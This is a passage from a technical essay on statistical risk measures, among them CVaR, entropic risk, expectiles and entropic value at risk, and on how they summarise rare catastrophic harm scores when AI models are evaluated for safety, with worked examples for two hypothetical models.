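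The result is the average over the worst 1% of inputs, which for model B consists of the 0.1% that are catastrophic and another 0.9% with minor harm. Some texts define CVaR as the average of all scores at or above the quantile. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give that definition only for continuous variables. It would be wrong for model B, where 1.1% of inputs score at least 1 and their average is 0.02/0.011, or about 1.82. Harm scores often have only a few possible values, so an evaluator should use the minimisation formula or split the group of inputs that score exactly at the quantile.

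Because φ is flat below zero, CVaR gives no credit when harm is below m. Model A has a CVaR of 1 at level 0.99, and it would still be 1 if minor harms occurred on half of all inputs. An evaluator who finds this too insensitive can give φ a slope g between 0 and 1 below zero. A little algebra then turns the OCE into

g × mean harm + (1 − g) × CVaR,

with the level of CVaR depending on the two slopes. For example, slopes of 0.5 and 50.5 give half the mean plus half the CVaR at level 0.99, which is 0.525 for model A and 0.96 for model B.

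### Mean plus variance

The function φ(x) = x + ax², with a positive, has the right value and slope at zero. The expression to minimise is E[X] + a E[(X − m)²], and the best m is the mean, so the result is

E[X] + a Var(X).

This would be an OCE if φ never decreased, but φ decreases in x when x is below −1/(2a), so replies much less harmful than m count against the model. With a = 0.3, a model that scores 0 or 10 with equal probability gets 12.5, as before. A model that scores 10 on every input has no variance and gets 10, so a model that always causes a catastrophe counts as safer than one that does so half the time.

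Making φ flat below its turning point, −1/(2a), restores the condition. With a = 0.3, the turning point is −1.67. The model that causes catastrophes half the time then has an OCE of 9.17, with m = 8.33, and correctly ranks as safer than the model that always causes them.

For rare harms, the correction usually makes no difference. Weber notes that the corrected version still equals the mean plus a multiple of the variance as long as no outcome is too much better than the mean. On a harm scale that starts at zero, this condition holds when the mean is at most 1/(2a). Models A and B meet it for any a up to 10, so the simple formula ranks them consistently.

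A risk measure that uses only the mean and variance gives the same value to any two distributions that share both. Hamm and colleagues compared a normal distribution with a heavier-tailed Student t distribution that had the same mean and variance. With a quartic function, the risk was 1.65 for the normal and 5.93 for the Student t.

### Expectiles

In the shortfall family, the function made of two straight lines gives an expectile. Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues (2014), in *Risk Measures with the CxLS property*, define it with a limit of zero and

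ℓ(x) = τ max(x, 0) − (1 − τ) max(−x, 0),

where τ is at least 1/2. The expectile is the m at which

τ E[max(X − m, 0)] = (1 − τ) E[max(m − X, 0)].

At τ = 1/2, the harm above m balances the harm below it, so m is the mean. At τ = 0.99, each unit above m has 99 times the weight of a unit below. For model B the equation is 0.99 × (0.02 − 0.011m) = 0.01 × 0.989m, which gives m of about 0.95. Model A's expectile is about 0.84. At τ = 0.9 the expectiles are 0.17 for model B and 0.32 for model A, so the ranking reverses between τ = 0.9 and τ = 0.99.

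An expectile is also the m that minimises an average squared error in which underestimates have weight τ and overestimates have weight 1 − τ. *Robust optimized certainty equivalents and quantiles for loss positions with distribution uncertainty* (Feng, Li and Tian, 2023) traces this definition to a 1987 paper by Newey and Powell. Unlike CVaR, an expectile depends on every score, including the small ones. But it has no description as simple as "the average of the worst 1%", which may matter if a developer has to explain the number to a board or a regulator.

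### Convex and coherent risk measures

Financial mathematicians judge summaries like these against a short list of axioms. In the sign convention for losses, which Aygün, Bellini and Laeven (2023), in *Elicitability of Return Risk Measures*, also use, the axioms for a summary R are:

- **Monotonicity:** if X ≤ Y on every input, then R(X) ≤ R(Y).
- **Translation invariance:** R(X + m) = R(X) + m for every constant m.
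- **Convexity:** R(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λR(X) + (1 − λ)R(Y) for every λ between 0 and 1.
- **Positive homogeneity:** R(bX) = bR(X) for every b ≥ 0.

A monetary risk measure satisfies the first two properties. A convex risk measure also satisfies convexity, and a coherent one satisfies all four. Many texts also require R(0) to be zero, which holds for shortfall risk only when the limit suits the function. With squared excess and a limit of 0.025, a harmless model has a shortfall risk of −0.16, but subtracting this constant from every result makes R(0) zero.

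Every shortfall risk with a convex ℓ is a convex risk measure. Suppose m₁ is a large enough allowance for X and m₂ is large enough for Y. Because ℓ is convex, any weighted average of m₁ and m₂ is large enough for the same weighted average of X and Y. A similar argument works for every OCE.

Quantiles are not convex, so the average of two scores can have a higher quantile than either score alone. Suppose two judges each give a score of 10 to 0.6% of replies and 0 to the rest, with no reply scored 10 by both. Each judge's 0.99 quantile is 0, but the average of their scores is 5 on 1.2% of replies, so its 0.99 quantile is 5.

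| Summary | Monetary | Convex | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quantile | Yes | No | No |
| Mean plus variance | No, not monotone | No | No |
| Entropic risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shortfall risk with squared excess | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expectile with τ ≥ 1/2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CVaR | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Expectiles and CVaR don't depend on the zero point or the unit of the harm scale, whereas every risk-averse certainty equivalent depends on at least one of them. According to Weber, a shortfall risk can be coherent only if ℓ consists of two straight lines. Similarly, an OCE whose φ(x) is greater than x everywhere except at zero can be coherent only if φ consists of two straight lines. CVaR, whose φ is flat below zero, is also coherent.

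A coherent measure is also subadditive, meaning that R(X + Y) ≤ R(X) + R(Y). Föllmer and Schied (2008), in *Convex and coherent risk measures*, point out that a bank can then give each trading desk its own risk limit and know that the bank's total risk is no more than the sum of the limits. A developer could do the same for the components of an AI agent if the agent's total harm is the sum of the harms from each component. Entropic risk does not give this guarantee, as the earlier example of two inputs with the same jailbreak showed.

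That may or may not count against entropic risk, depending on the harm. Föllmer and Schied proposed convex measures in 2002 because risk can grow faster than the size of a position, for example when a large holding is hard to sell. Positive homogeneity rules this out by requiring that doubling every harm exactly doubles the result. An evaluator who thinks one accident with 2,000 victims is more than twice as bad as one with 1,000 has a reason to reject coherence, unless the harm scores already reflect that judgement.

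If someone trusts the zero point of the score scale but not its unit, they can divide scores by the allowance instead of subtracting it. Aygün and colleagues study Orlicz premia, defined as the smallest positive s for which E[Φ(X/s)] ≤ 1, where Φ is an increasing function. With Φ(x) = x², s is the square root of E[X²], which is the certainty equivalent for squared scores. They prove that expectiles are the only convex Orlicz premia that are also translation invariant.

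### Elicitability

Suppose two teams forecast a model's risk before release and the developer later collects harm scores from real use. To compare the forecasts, the developer needs a scoring function S(m, x), which gives the penalty for forecasting m when the harm is x. A summary is elicitable if some scoring function makes the expected penalty lowest only when the forecast equals the true summary. Squared error does this for the mean. For the quantile at level α, the penalty is α times the error for an underestimate and 1 − α times the error for an overestimate.

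The scoring function has to match the summary being forecast. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew how the prices arose and always gave the correct mean. An "optimist" forecast 5 every day and a "pessimist" forecast 0.05. The informed forecaster won easily on squared error, but the pessimist narrowly won on absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist won on error relative to the forecast. The informed forecaster lost on those two scores because neither rewards forecasting the mean.

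Every shortfall risk with a strictly increasing ℓ is elicitable, under mild conditions, because it solves a minimisation problem. If L is a function whose derivative is ℓ, then the score cm + L(x − m) has the lowest expected value when E[ℓ(X − m)] = c. For entropic risk, a suitable score is

m + (exp(θ(x − m)) − 1)/θ.

For model B at θ = 0.5, the correct forecast of 0.286 has an expected score of 0.286. Forecasting the mean, 0.02, gives a worse expected score of 0.305. But a sample of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing no catastrophes, and in that case the forecast of 0.02 would usually score better.

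An OCE is the minimum value of such a problem rather than its solution, so it generally cannot be elicited on its own. If the same forecast is best under two distributions, it must also be best under any mixture of them. So if two models have the same value of an elicitable summary, sending a random half of the inputs to each must leave that value unchanged. CVaR fails this test. Model B has a CVaR of 1.9 at level 0.99, and so does a model that scores 1.9 on every input, but an even mixture of the two has a CVaR of about 2.3, because the same m must now be used for both models, whose best values of m were 1 and 1.9.

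Entropic risk is an exception because its OCE equals its best m. *Bayes risk, elicitability, and the Expected Shortfall* (Embrechts, Mao and colleagues, 2021) proves that entropic risk measures are the only risk measures in its framework that are both elicitable and the minimum of an expected loss.

Delbaen and colleagues show that any convex measure that passes the mixture test is a shortfall risk, possibly with a function ℓ that becomes infinite. This confirmed the result in *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) that expectiles are the only elicitable coherent measures that depend solely on the distribution. More measures are elicitable if they don't have to be coherent. In *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025), Ince, Moresco and colleagues derive the summary from the scoring function. They multiply a penalty for the size of the error by a factor that treats overestimates and underestimates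 differently, which can produce new measures that are convex but not coherent.

After Gneiting showed that CVaR isn't elicitable, some people argued that banks should keep using quantiles. The argument lost most of its force when *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) showed that CVaR is elicitable together with the quantile at the same level. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) gives a general construction that covers OCEs. The forecaster reports both m and the OCE, r, and receives the score

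H(r) + h(r) × (m + φ(x − m) − r),

where h is positive and strictly decreasing, and H is a function whose derivative is h. Since h(r) is positive, the best m is the one that minimises the OCE expression. Given that m, the expected score is lowest when r is the OCE itself. A team that forecasts CVaR therefore only has to report its quantile as well.

Elicitability matters for comparing forecasts of one model's risk, but not for estimating the CVaR of two models and picking the model with the lower estimate. Even for forecasts, *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) warns that it is unclear how to apply the theory when each observation comes from a different distribution. The same difficulty arises with deployed models whenever the mix of users and requests changes.

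## Relative entropy and the worst plausible mix of inputs

The summaries so far take the evaluation distribution P as given. A deployed model will receive a different mix of inputs, and an evaluator who can't predict that mix might want to know the mean harm under the worst plausible one. One answer is entropic risk, which equals the maximum, over all possible mixes, of the mean harm minus a penalty that grows with the mix's distance from P. OCEs and shortfall risk have the same form with different penalties.

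Suppose for now that the model always gives the same reply to the same input, so each input i has a single score X(i).

### Relative entropy

Let Q be another distribution over the same inputs. Its relative entropy with respect to P, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(i) ln[Q(i)/P(i)],

where the sum runs over inputs. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. Jensen's inequality, applied to the logarithm, shows that relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when Q and P are the same. It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. Pichler and Schlotter (2018), in *Entropy Based Risk Measures*, point out that it is not symmetric and does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

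Suppose Q keeps a share s of the inputs and drops the rest. Each remaining input becomes 1/s times as likely, so the relative entropy is ln(1/s). Keeping half of the inputs gives 0.69 nats, and keeping one in a thousand gives 6.9.

### The Donsker–Varadhan formula

Write E_Q[X] for the mean harm when inputs come from Q. The Donsker–Varadhan formula is

ρ(X; θ) = max over Q of { E_Q[X] − KL(Q‖P)/θ }.

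Föllmer and Knispel, in *Convex Risk Measures*, use the right-hand side as the definition of entropic risk and derive the exponential formula from it. The proof is short. It compares Q with the tilted distribution, which reweights each input according to its harm:

P_θ(i) = P(i) exp(θX(i)) / E[exp(θX)].

The logarithm of P_θ(i)/P(i) is θX(i) − θρ(X; θ). For any Q, therefore,

KL(Q‖P_θ) = KL(Q‖P) − θE_Q[X] + θρ(X; θ),

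and after dividing by θ and rearranging,

E_Q[X] − KL(Q‖P)/θ = ρ(X; θ) − KL(Q‖P_θ)/θ.

The last term is zero when Q is the tilted distribution and positive for every other Q. The left-hand side is therefore largest at the tilted distribution, where it equals the entropic risk.

For model B at θ = 0.5, tilting multiplies the weight of a minor harm by e^0.5 and the weight of a catastrophe by e^5, then divides all the weights by 1.154 so that they sum to 1. Catastrophic inputs rise from 0.1% to 12.9% of the total, and minor ones from 1% to 1.4%. Mean harm rises from 0.02 to 1.30. The relative entropy is 0.507 nats, so the penalty is 0.507/0.5 = 1.014, and the entropic risk is 1.30 − 1.014 = 0.286.

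Smaller and larger shifts both give less. In the other rows below, catastrophes become more common and the remaining inputs keep their original proportions:

| Share of catastrophic inputs | Mean harm | Charge at θ = 0.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (no shift) | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.110 | 0.028 | 0.082 |
| 12.9% (tilted distribution) | 1.300 | 1.014 | 0.286 |
| 30% | 3.007 | 2.924 | 0.083 |
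| 100% | 10 | 13.8 | −3.8 |

The first row gives the mean harm, and the last gives M + (ln p)/θ, where M is the top score and p is its probability. Both values appeared earlier as lower bounds on entropic risk.

The worst mix differs between models. For model A at θ = 0.5, minor harms rise only from 5% to 8%, a shift with a relative entropy of 0.008 nats, because model A has no severe failures to justify a larger penalty. The formula also shows why entropic risk lacks proportionality. If every score doubles, the gain from any shift doubles but the penalty stays the same, so larger shifts become worthwhile.

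The formula also gives the evaluator a guarantee about deployment. For every Q and every θ,

E_Q[X] ≤ ρ(X; θ) + KL(Q‖P)/θ.

If model B's deployment inputs differ from P by 0.1 nats, its mean harm in deployment is at most 0.286 + 0.2 = 0.486. Ram, Larsson and colleagues (2026), in *Strong duality for the GROW criterion*, express the same relationship as a formula for relative entropy, which is the largest value of E_Q[X] − ln E[exp(X)] over all bounded functions X. No smaller penalty would therefore make the inequality hold for every possible set of harm scores.

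### Other charges for a shift

For an OCE, the charge depends on the disutility function φ. Let Z(i) = Q(i)/P(i) be the factor by which Q changes the probability of input i, and define the convex conjugate of φ as

φ*(z) = max over x of { xz − φ(x) }.

Then

OCE(X) = max over Q of { E_Q[X] − E[φ*(Z)] }.

Statisticians call this kind of penalty a φ-divergence, although the φ in that name stands for the function applied to Z, which here is φ*.

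Half of the proof follows directly from the definition of φ*, which implies φ(x) ≥ xz − φ*(z) for every x and z. Setting x = X − m and z = Z, then taking expectations, gives

m + E[φ(X − m)] ≥ E_Q[X] − E[φ*(Z)]

for every m and every Q. The two sides are equal when m is the best choice in the OCE and Z = φ′(X − m). This Z defines a genuine distribution, since the condition for the best m is E[φ′(X − m)] = 1. Kaakaï, Matoussi and Tamtalini (2022), in *Multivariate Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Measures and their Numerical Computation*, prove the result for several portfolios at once. The slope of the disutility function therefore has a second meaning: it is the factor by which the worst mix multiplies the frequency of each input.

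| Summary | Charge for a shift |
|---|---|
| Mean harm | Infinite for any shift |
| Entropic risk | E[Z ln Z]/θ, which is KL(Q‖P)/θ |
| CVaR at level α | Zero if Z ≤ 1/(1 − α) for every input, otherwise infinite |
| Mean plus a × variance | Var(Z)/(4a) |

CVaR at level 0.99 is thus the worst mean harm when no input can become more than 100 times as frequent. For model B, catastrophes can rise from 0.1% to 10%, and minor harms can make up the other 90%. The mean harm is then 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, as before.

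The last row of the table shows that the mean plus variance can give an impossible result. With a = 0.3 and the model that scores 0 or 10 with equal probability, the maximum is reached when Z is 4 for the catastrophes and −2 for the harmless replies, so Q gives catastrophes a "probability" of 2 and harmless replies a "probability" of −1. Mean harm under this Q is 20, and subtracting the charge of 7.5 gives 12.5, which is above the highest possible score of 10. If Z can't be negative, the worst Q contains only catastrophes. Subtracting a charge of 0.83 from its mean harm of 10 gives the corrected value of 9.17.

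Shortfall risk has a more complicated charge. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, give it, in their notation for gains, as the smallest value over λ > 0 of

(c + E[ℓ*(λZ)])/λ,

where c is the limit on expected disutility and ℓ* is the convex conjugate of ℓ. For squared excess, the best λ reduces this to the square root of c × E[Z²]. With the limit at 0.025, the worst mix for model B consists entirely of catastrophes. Z is then 1,000 on those inputs, E[Z²] is also 1,000, and the charge is 5, so shortfall risk is 10 − 5 = 5. Even Q = P carries a charge of 0.16 here, which is why a harmless model had a shortfall risk of −0.16. For the exponential function, Weber gives the charge as (KL(Q‖P) − ln c)/θ, the entropic charge plus a constant.

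Nearly every convex risk measure has a formula of this type. Föllmer and Weber describe the distributions Q as plausible models, taken more or less seriously depending on the charge. For a coherent measure, the charge is always zero or infinite, so the evaluator reports the worst mean harm over a fixed set of allowed mixes.

### Entropic value at risk

The evaluator can also set a firm limit on relative entropy instead of charging for it. Ahmadi-Javid (2012), in *Entropic Value-at-Risk*, introduced the resulting measure, which for harm is

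EVaR at level α = max { E_Q[X] : KL(Q‖P) ≤ c }, with c = ln(1/(1 − α)).

The guarantee above makes it easy to compute. When KL(Q‖P) is at most c, E_Q[X] can't exceed ρ(X; θ) + c/θ for any θ, and so

EVaR = min over θ > 0 of { ρ(X; θ) + c/θ }.

The two expressions agree because, at the best θ, the tilted distribution has relative entropy c. Föllmer and Knispel show that such a θ exists unless c is at least −ln p, where p is the probability of the top score. In that case, the cap on relative entropy allows a mix made up entirely of the worst inputs, so EVaR equals the top score. Ahmadi-Javid's 2012 addendum extends the formula from bounded losses to all losses for which E[exp(θX)] is finite at every θ.

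The name EVaR comes from a second derivation. By the earlier bound, X exceeds its entropic risk by s or more with probability at most exp(−θs), which equals 1 − α when s = c/θ. EVaR is therefore the lowest threshold that this bound can guarantee at level α. Can and Gürbüzbalaban (2022), in *Entropic Risk-Averse Generalized Momentum Methods*, use EVaR this way for training algorithms with noisy gradients. They bound the entropic risk of the remaining error at each θ, then choose the θ that gives the tightest limit on large errors.

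EVaR is never below CVaR at the same level, because a mix in which no input becomes more than 1/(1 − α) times as frequent has a relative entropy of at most ln(1/(1 − α)). At level 0.99, c is 4.61 nats and the best θ for model B is about 0.80, which gives an EVaR of 7.49, compared with a CVaR of 1.9 and a quantile of 1. Model A's EVaR is 1, its maximum. CVaR limits the increase in each input's frequency separately, while relative entropy limits only an average, so catastrophes can become almost 750 times as frequent and make up three-quarters of the mix. An evaluator who replaces CVaR with EVaR but keeps the level at 0.99 becomes far more cautious, perhaps without meaning to. As a compromise, Pichler and Schlotter offer a family of measures based on Rényi entropy that runs from CVaR to EVaR.

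One advantage of a firm limit is that the evaluator can choose c in nats without matching it to the unit of harm, because EVaR is coherent.

Unlike entropic risk, EVaR is not additive over independent inputs. Föllmer and Knispel show that if one limit c applies to the total of n independent losses, the EVaR per loss falls towards the mean as n grows, and the excess over the mean is roughly the standard deviation times √(2c/n). For a million inputs to model B and c = 4.61, EVaR per input is about 0.021, barely above the mean of 0.02. This happens because relative entropy adds over independent inputs, so a limit of 4.61 nats on the whole deployment allows very little relative entropy per input. Entropic risk at θ = 0.5 stays at 0.286 per input however many inputs there are. An evaluator who prefers EVaR should therefore set the limit per input.

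### Multiplier preferences

Economists arrived at the same formula through doubts about their own models. Hansen and Sargent proposed in 2001 that a decision-maker who has a best guess at the probabilities but doesn't fully trust it should also consider other distributions, and add to the expected utility under each one a penalty proportional to its relative entropy from the best guess. The decision-maker then judges each option by its lowest total. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) describes an imaginary opponent, "Nature", who picks the distribution and bears the penalty. If utility is minus the harm score, the lowest total is minus the entropic risk. Strzalecki's θ is the inverse of the one used here, so a higher value means more trust in P.

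Strzalecki gives a reason to use relative entropy rather than some other penalty. He starts from a broad class of preferences that allows almost any penalty and adds Savage's sure-thing principle, which is that if two options have the same results in some event, those results shouldn't affect the choice between them. If at least three separate events matter to the decision-maker, relative entropy is the only penalty consistent with the principle, apart from the limiting case of full trust in P.

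CVaR breaks the principle. Suppose model C causes a harm of 1 on 1% of inputs, model D causes a harm of 3 on 0.2%, and neither does any other harm. At level 0.99, CVaR is 1 for C and 0.6 for D, so D looks safer. Now suppose that both models also cause the same catastrophes, scoring 10, on another 0.8% of inputs. CVaR becomes 8.2 for C and 8.6 for D, so C now looks safer, even though the added harm is identical for both. Entropic risk can't reverse its ranking in this way, because it ranks models by the average of exp(θX), and the shared catastrophes add the same amount to both averages. This matters to anyone who compares models category by category.

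Strzalecki's result also shows that when the outcome depends only on which state of the world occurs, multiplier preferences rank options exactly as expected utility does with a more curved utility function. We therefore can't tell from an evaluator's rankings of these options alone whether the evaluator distrusts P or thinks severe harms are worse than their scores imply. Separating the two motives requires a second source of chance with known probabilities. Economists use Ellsberg's urns, where most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix.

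Safety evaluations have a similar pair of sources of uncertainty when the model's replies vary. The future mix of inputs is unknown, but a developer can measure how often each input gets a harmful reply by sampling many replies to it. Strzalecki's formula takes a plain average over the known source and applies the exponential only to the unknown one. An evaluator who distrusts only the input mix should therefore average the scores for each input first, then compute the entropic risk of those averages.

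This is the opposite of the earlier advice to apply the exponential before averaging, which suits someone averse to severe harm itself. The earlier model with a 0.001 probability of catastrophe on every input has an entropic risk of 0.275 at θ = 0.5, but no change in the mix of inputs can raise its mean harm above 0.01. The tilted distribution that gives 0.275 changes how often the model samples a catastrophic reply and leaves the mix of inputs the same. If the catastrophes instead come from one input in a thousand that always triggers them, both calculations give 0.275.

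Hansen and Sargent had in mind models that are hard to tell apart statistically, so a rough check on θ is how many inputs it would take to distinguish the tilted distribution from P. At θ = 0.5, model B's tilted distribution differs from P by 0.507 nats. Ten inputs drawn from it would raise the log odds in its favour by about 5 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 160, so anyone monitoring harm scores would notice the change almost at once. At θ = 0.1, catastrophes rise only to 0.27% and the difference is 0.001 nats, so the same evidence would take about 4,800 inputs. By this standard, θ = 0.5 guards against an implausibly large shift, but an evaluator might still want protection from a shift that is obvious only after the first catastrophes.

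### Inputs missing from the test

Relative entropy is infinite whenever Q gives positive probability to something that P excludes, so Q can't include a jailbreak that is missing from P, whatever the value of θ. The restriction is tighter with real data, because the evaluator usually has to use the test set in place of P, and Q can then only reweight the test inputs. If none of 1,000 test inputs causes a catastrophe in model B, the model's estimated entropic risk is at most 1 at every θ.

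One partial remedy is to include in P some of each kind of input the evaluator is worried about. If a tenth of the inputs in P come from red teaming, a shift to only red-teaming inputs has a relative entropy of at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats. This helps only with attacks that someone has already thought of.

Relative entropy also ignores how similar inputs are. It treats a translation of a test prompt as no closer to the test set than a prompt on an entirely new subject. Transport distances, such as the Wasserstein distance, account for similarity by measuring how much probability has to move and how far. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey methods that use either kind of measure to define a neighbourhood of P, then find the best decision under the worst distribution in it.

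Bartl, Drapeau and Tangpi (2017), in *Computational aspects of robust optimized certainty equivalents and option pricing*, calculate worst-case OCEs when the loss distribution can move by a limited transport distance. If scores can move by δ on average, the worst CVaR at level α is the original CVaR plus δ/(1 − α). With δ = 0.01 and α = 0.99, CVaR rises from 1 to 2 for model A and from 1.9 to 2.9 for model B. Model A's result now allows for harms worse than any in the test, which no reweighting of P could produce. But every model's CVaR rises by the same amount, so their ranking can't change. For an exponential disutility function on a scale with no top score, the worst case is infinite, because moving a tiny share of replies far enough up the scale takes little transport distance but can raise expected disutility without limit.

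These results concern distances between scores. To use distances between prompts, an evaluator would need a measure of similarity between prompts and would have to test more of them to learn how the model behaves near the tested ones.

### Attackers

An attacker who knows one of model B's catastrophic inputs can send only that input. Mean harm is then 10, but the relative entropy is at least 6.9 nats, so at θ = 0.5 the penalty is at least 13.8 and this mix does not affect the result. Strzalecki's formulation penalises Nature for choosing unusual distributions, but an attacker faces no such penalty and may find it no harder to send one dangerous prompt a thousand times than to send a thousand ordinary ones.

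An attacker has to put effort into finding harmful inputs. Suppose an attacker draws n inputs at random from P and uses the most harmful. No input becomes more than n times as likely as under P, so the expected harm is at most CVaR at level 1 − 1/n. For model B, 100 tries give an expected harm of 1.53, below the CVaR of 1.9 at level 0.99. With 1,000 tries, the expected harm is 6.69. CVaR therefore fits this threat better than entropic risk, and the evaluator can set its level by estimating the attacker's effort. Real attackers learn from failed attempts and share successful ones, so n should be well above the number of prompts any one person would try.

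If an attacker has unlimited tries, the relevant figure is the maximum score over all the inputs they could find. Kuhn and colleagues note that planning for the worst single case can be too conservative, partly because it treats every case equally, however unlikely. That objection is weaker here because an attacker who has found the worst input can repeat it as often as they like.

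## How much each summary counts a rare catastrophe

A summary's exchange rate is the number of minor failures that count as much as one catastrophe. It equals the increase in the summary when a tiny share of a model's harmless replies become catastrophes, which score 10, divided by the increase when the same share become minor failures, which score 1. The first increase is usually larger.

The failure rate has an exchange rate of 1, and mean harm has an exchange rate of 10. For entropic risk it is

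(exp(10θ) − 1)/(exp(θ) − 1),

which is about 16 at θ = 0.1, 39 at θ = 0.25, 227 at θ = 0.5 and 12,800 at θ = 1. Models A and B break even at an exchange rate of 40, which is why their ranking reverses at a θ of about 0.25.

### What sets the exchange rate

For an OCE, the exchange rate depends on the disutility function φ and on m, the amount of harm that the evaluator accepts in advance:

(φ(10 − m) − φ(−m))/(φ(1 − m) − φ(−m)).

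A tiny change in the model's behaviour also moves the best m slightly, but this has no first-order effect on the OCE because m is already at the minimum. With the exponential function, m cancels out of the exchange rate between minor failures and catastrophes, so entropic risk has the same rate for every model. With most other functions the rate depends on m, so the same minor failure can count for more, relative to a catastrophe, in one model than in another.

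The drawback of this constancy is that the exchange rate is very sensitive to θ and to the scores. Above about θ = 0.5, raising θ by 0.1 more than doubles the rate. If a judge scores catastrophes 9 instead of 10, the rate falls from 10 to 9 under mean harm, but from 12,800 to 4,700 under entropic risk at θ = 1. Two careful judges could easily disagree by one point about how bad a catastrophe is.

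Published severity weights are much flatter. In European rail regulation, the official definition from ERA, the EU's railway agency, counts one serious injury as 0.1 deaths (*Fatalities and weighted serious injuries (FWSIs)*). *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a monthly failure budget for companies that use language models, in which a critical failure counts three times and a high-severity failure twice. The steepest of these weights are in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on requests for specialist medical advice and weights mild, moderate and severe errors 1:8:24.

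Wu and colleagues chose the medical weights by searching a grid of possible values and picking the lowest ones at which small changes barely altered the ranking of models. This makes the leaderboard stable, but it doesn't take into account how many mild errors a patient would accept to avoid a severe one, so the ranking can still give severe errors the wrong weight relative to mild ones.

Entropic risk also can't reproduce the 1:8:24 weights if mild, moderate and severe errors have scores of 1, 2 and 3. A moderate error then counts as e^θ + 1 mild ones, so a weight of 8 requires e^θ = 7. Because the disutility is exponential, each further step in severity adds seven times as much as the step before, and a severe error counts as 1 + 7 + 49 = 57 mild ones instead of 24. An evaluator who wants 1:8:24 has to space the scores unevenly or use a different disutility function.

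A threshold also sets how much a severe failure counts relative to a milder one, though less visibly. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for generating tests of a chosen behaviour, in which a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The paper mainly reports the share of conversations scoring at least 7, which counts a 10 the same as a 7 and gives no weight to a 6. The tool can also report the average score. Measured from the lowest score of 1, a 10 adds 1.5 times as much to that average as a 7 does, and 1.8 times as much as a 6.

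### The linear and logarithmic regimes of entropic risk

An exchange rate compares two kinds of failure. It doesn't tell the evaluator how far the summary falls when a developer makes catastrophes rarer. Suppose a model's only failures are catastrophes with score c and probability p. Its entropic risk is

(1/θ) ln[1 + p(exp(θc) − 1)].

When p exp(θc) is well below 1, the entropic risk is about p(exp(θc) − 1)/θ, because ln(1 + y) ≈ y for small y. This is proportional to p, so a tenfold cut in catastrophes also cuts the entropic risk tenfold. When p exp(θc) is far above 1, the entropic risk is about c + (ln p)/θ, and a tenfold cut in catastrophes lowers it by a fixed amount, (ln 10)/θ ≈ 2.3/θ.

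The change between the two regimes happens around p = exp(−θc). For a score of 10, that is about 1 in 150 inputs at θ = 0.5 and 1 in 22,000 at θ = 1. Model B's catastrophes, at 1 in 1,000, are in the linear regime at θ = 0.5 and in the logarithmic regime at θ = 1. The table varies their frequency and keeps minor failures at 1% of inputs:

| Share of catastrophic inputs | Mean harm | Entropic risk, θ = 0.5 | Entropic risk, θ = 1 |
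|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.01 | 5.51 | 7.70 |
| 1% | 0.11 | 1.82 | 5.40 |
| 0.1% (model B) | 0.02 | 0.286 | 3.14 |
| 0.01% | 0.011 | 0.042 | 1.17 |
| 0.001% | 0.0101 | 0.016 | 0.21 |
| None | 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.017 |

At θ = 1, cutting model B's catastrophe rate from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers its entropic risk by 1.97, from 3.14 to 1.17. Cutting the rate from 10% to 1% lowers it by 2.30, or about ln 10. The first drop is slightly smaller because entropic risk is no longer quite logarithmic in the catastrophe rate when the rate is that low. Over a million inputs, the cut from 10% to 1% prevents 90,000 catastrophes and the cut from 0.1% to 0.01% prevents 900, yet entropic risk falls by a similar amount in both cases.

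This does not affect the ranking of models, which depends only on the mean of exp(θX), a quantity linear in p in both regimes. At θ = 1, that mean falls from 23.0 to 3.2 when model B's catastrophes become ten times rarer. The regime matters when someone reads differences in entropic risk as amounts of harm prevented, or subtracts entropic risk from a usefulness score. At high θ, both uses undervalue removing common catastrophes relative to removing rare ones.

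The exchange rate stays the same across the regimes as well. Turning a tiny share ε of harmless replies into failures with score x raises entropic risk by about

ε × (exp(θx) − 1)/(θ E[exp(θX)]).

Statisticians call the effect of a tiny change in a distribution its influence function. Sadana and colleagues calculate one for an insurer's losses, and there too the effect grows exponentially with the size of the loss. The denominator doesn't depend on x. For model B at θ = 1, catastrophes raise E[exp(θX)] from 1.02 to 23.0, so any further failure adds about 1/23 as much as it would in a model without catastrophes. Catastrophes still count 12,800 times as much as minor failures, but eliminating all 10,000 minor failures per million inputs would lower model B's entropic risk by less than 0.001.

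### CVaR at low failure rates

In CVaR, the average harm over the worst 1 − α share of inputs, a reply's weight depends on its rank among the model's replies, whereas in entropic risk it depends on the score itself. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the mean, the quantile and CVaR as weighted averages of quantiles. The mean weights every quantile equally, while CVaR gives equal weight to quantiles above level α and none to those below it.

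This makes CVaR much less sensitive to severity than its reputation suggests. When scores start at zero and the failure rate is at most 1 − α,

CVaR at level α = mean harm/(1 − α).

To prove it, take the minimisation formula

m + E[max(X − m, 0)]/(1 − α).

At m = 0 this equals E[X]/(1 − α), and no other m gives a smaller value. Raising m from zero to d adds d to the first term and reduces the second by at most d, because at most a share 1 − α of inputs score above zero. Lowering m from zero to −d reduces the first term by d and raises the second by d/(1 − α), which is at least d.

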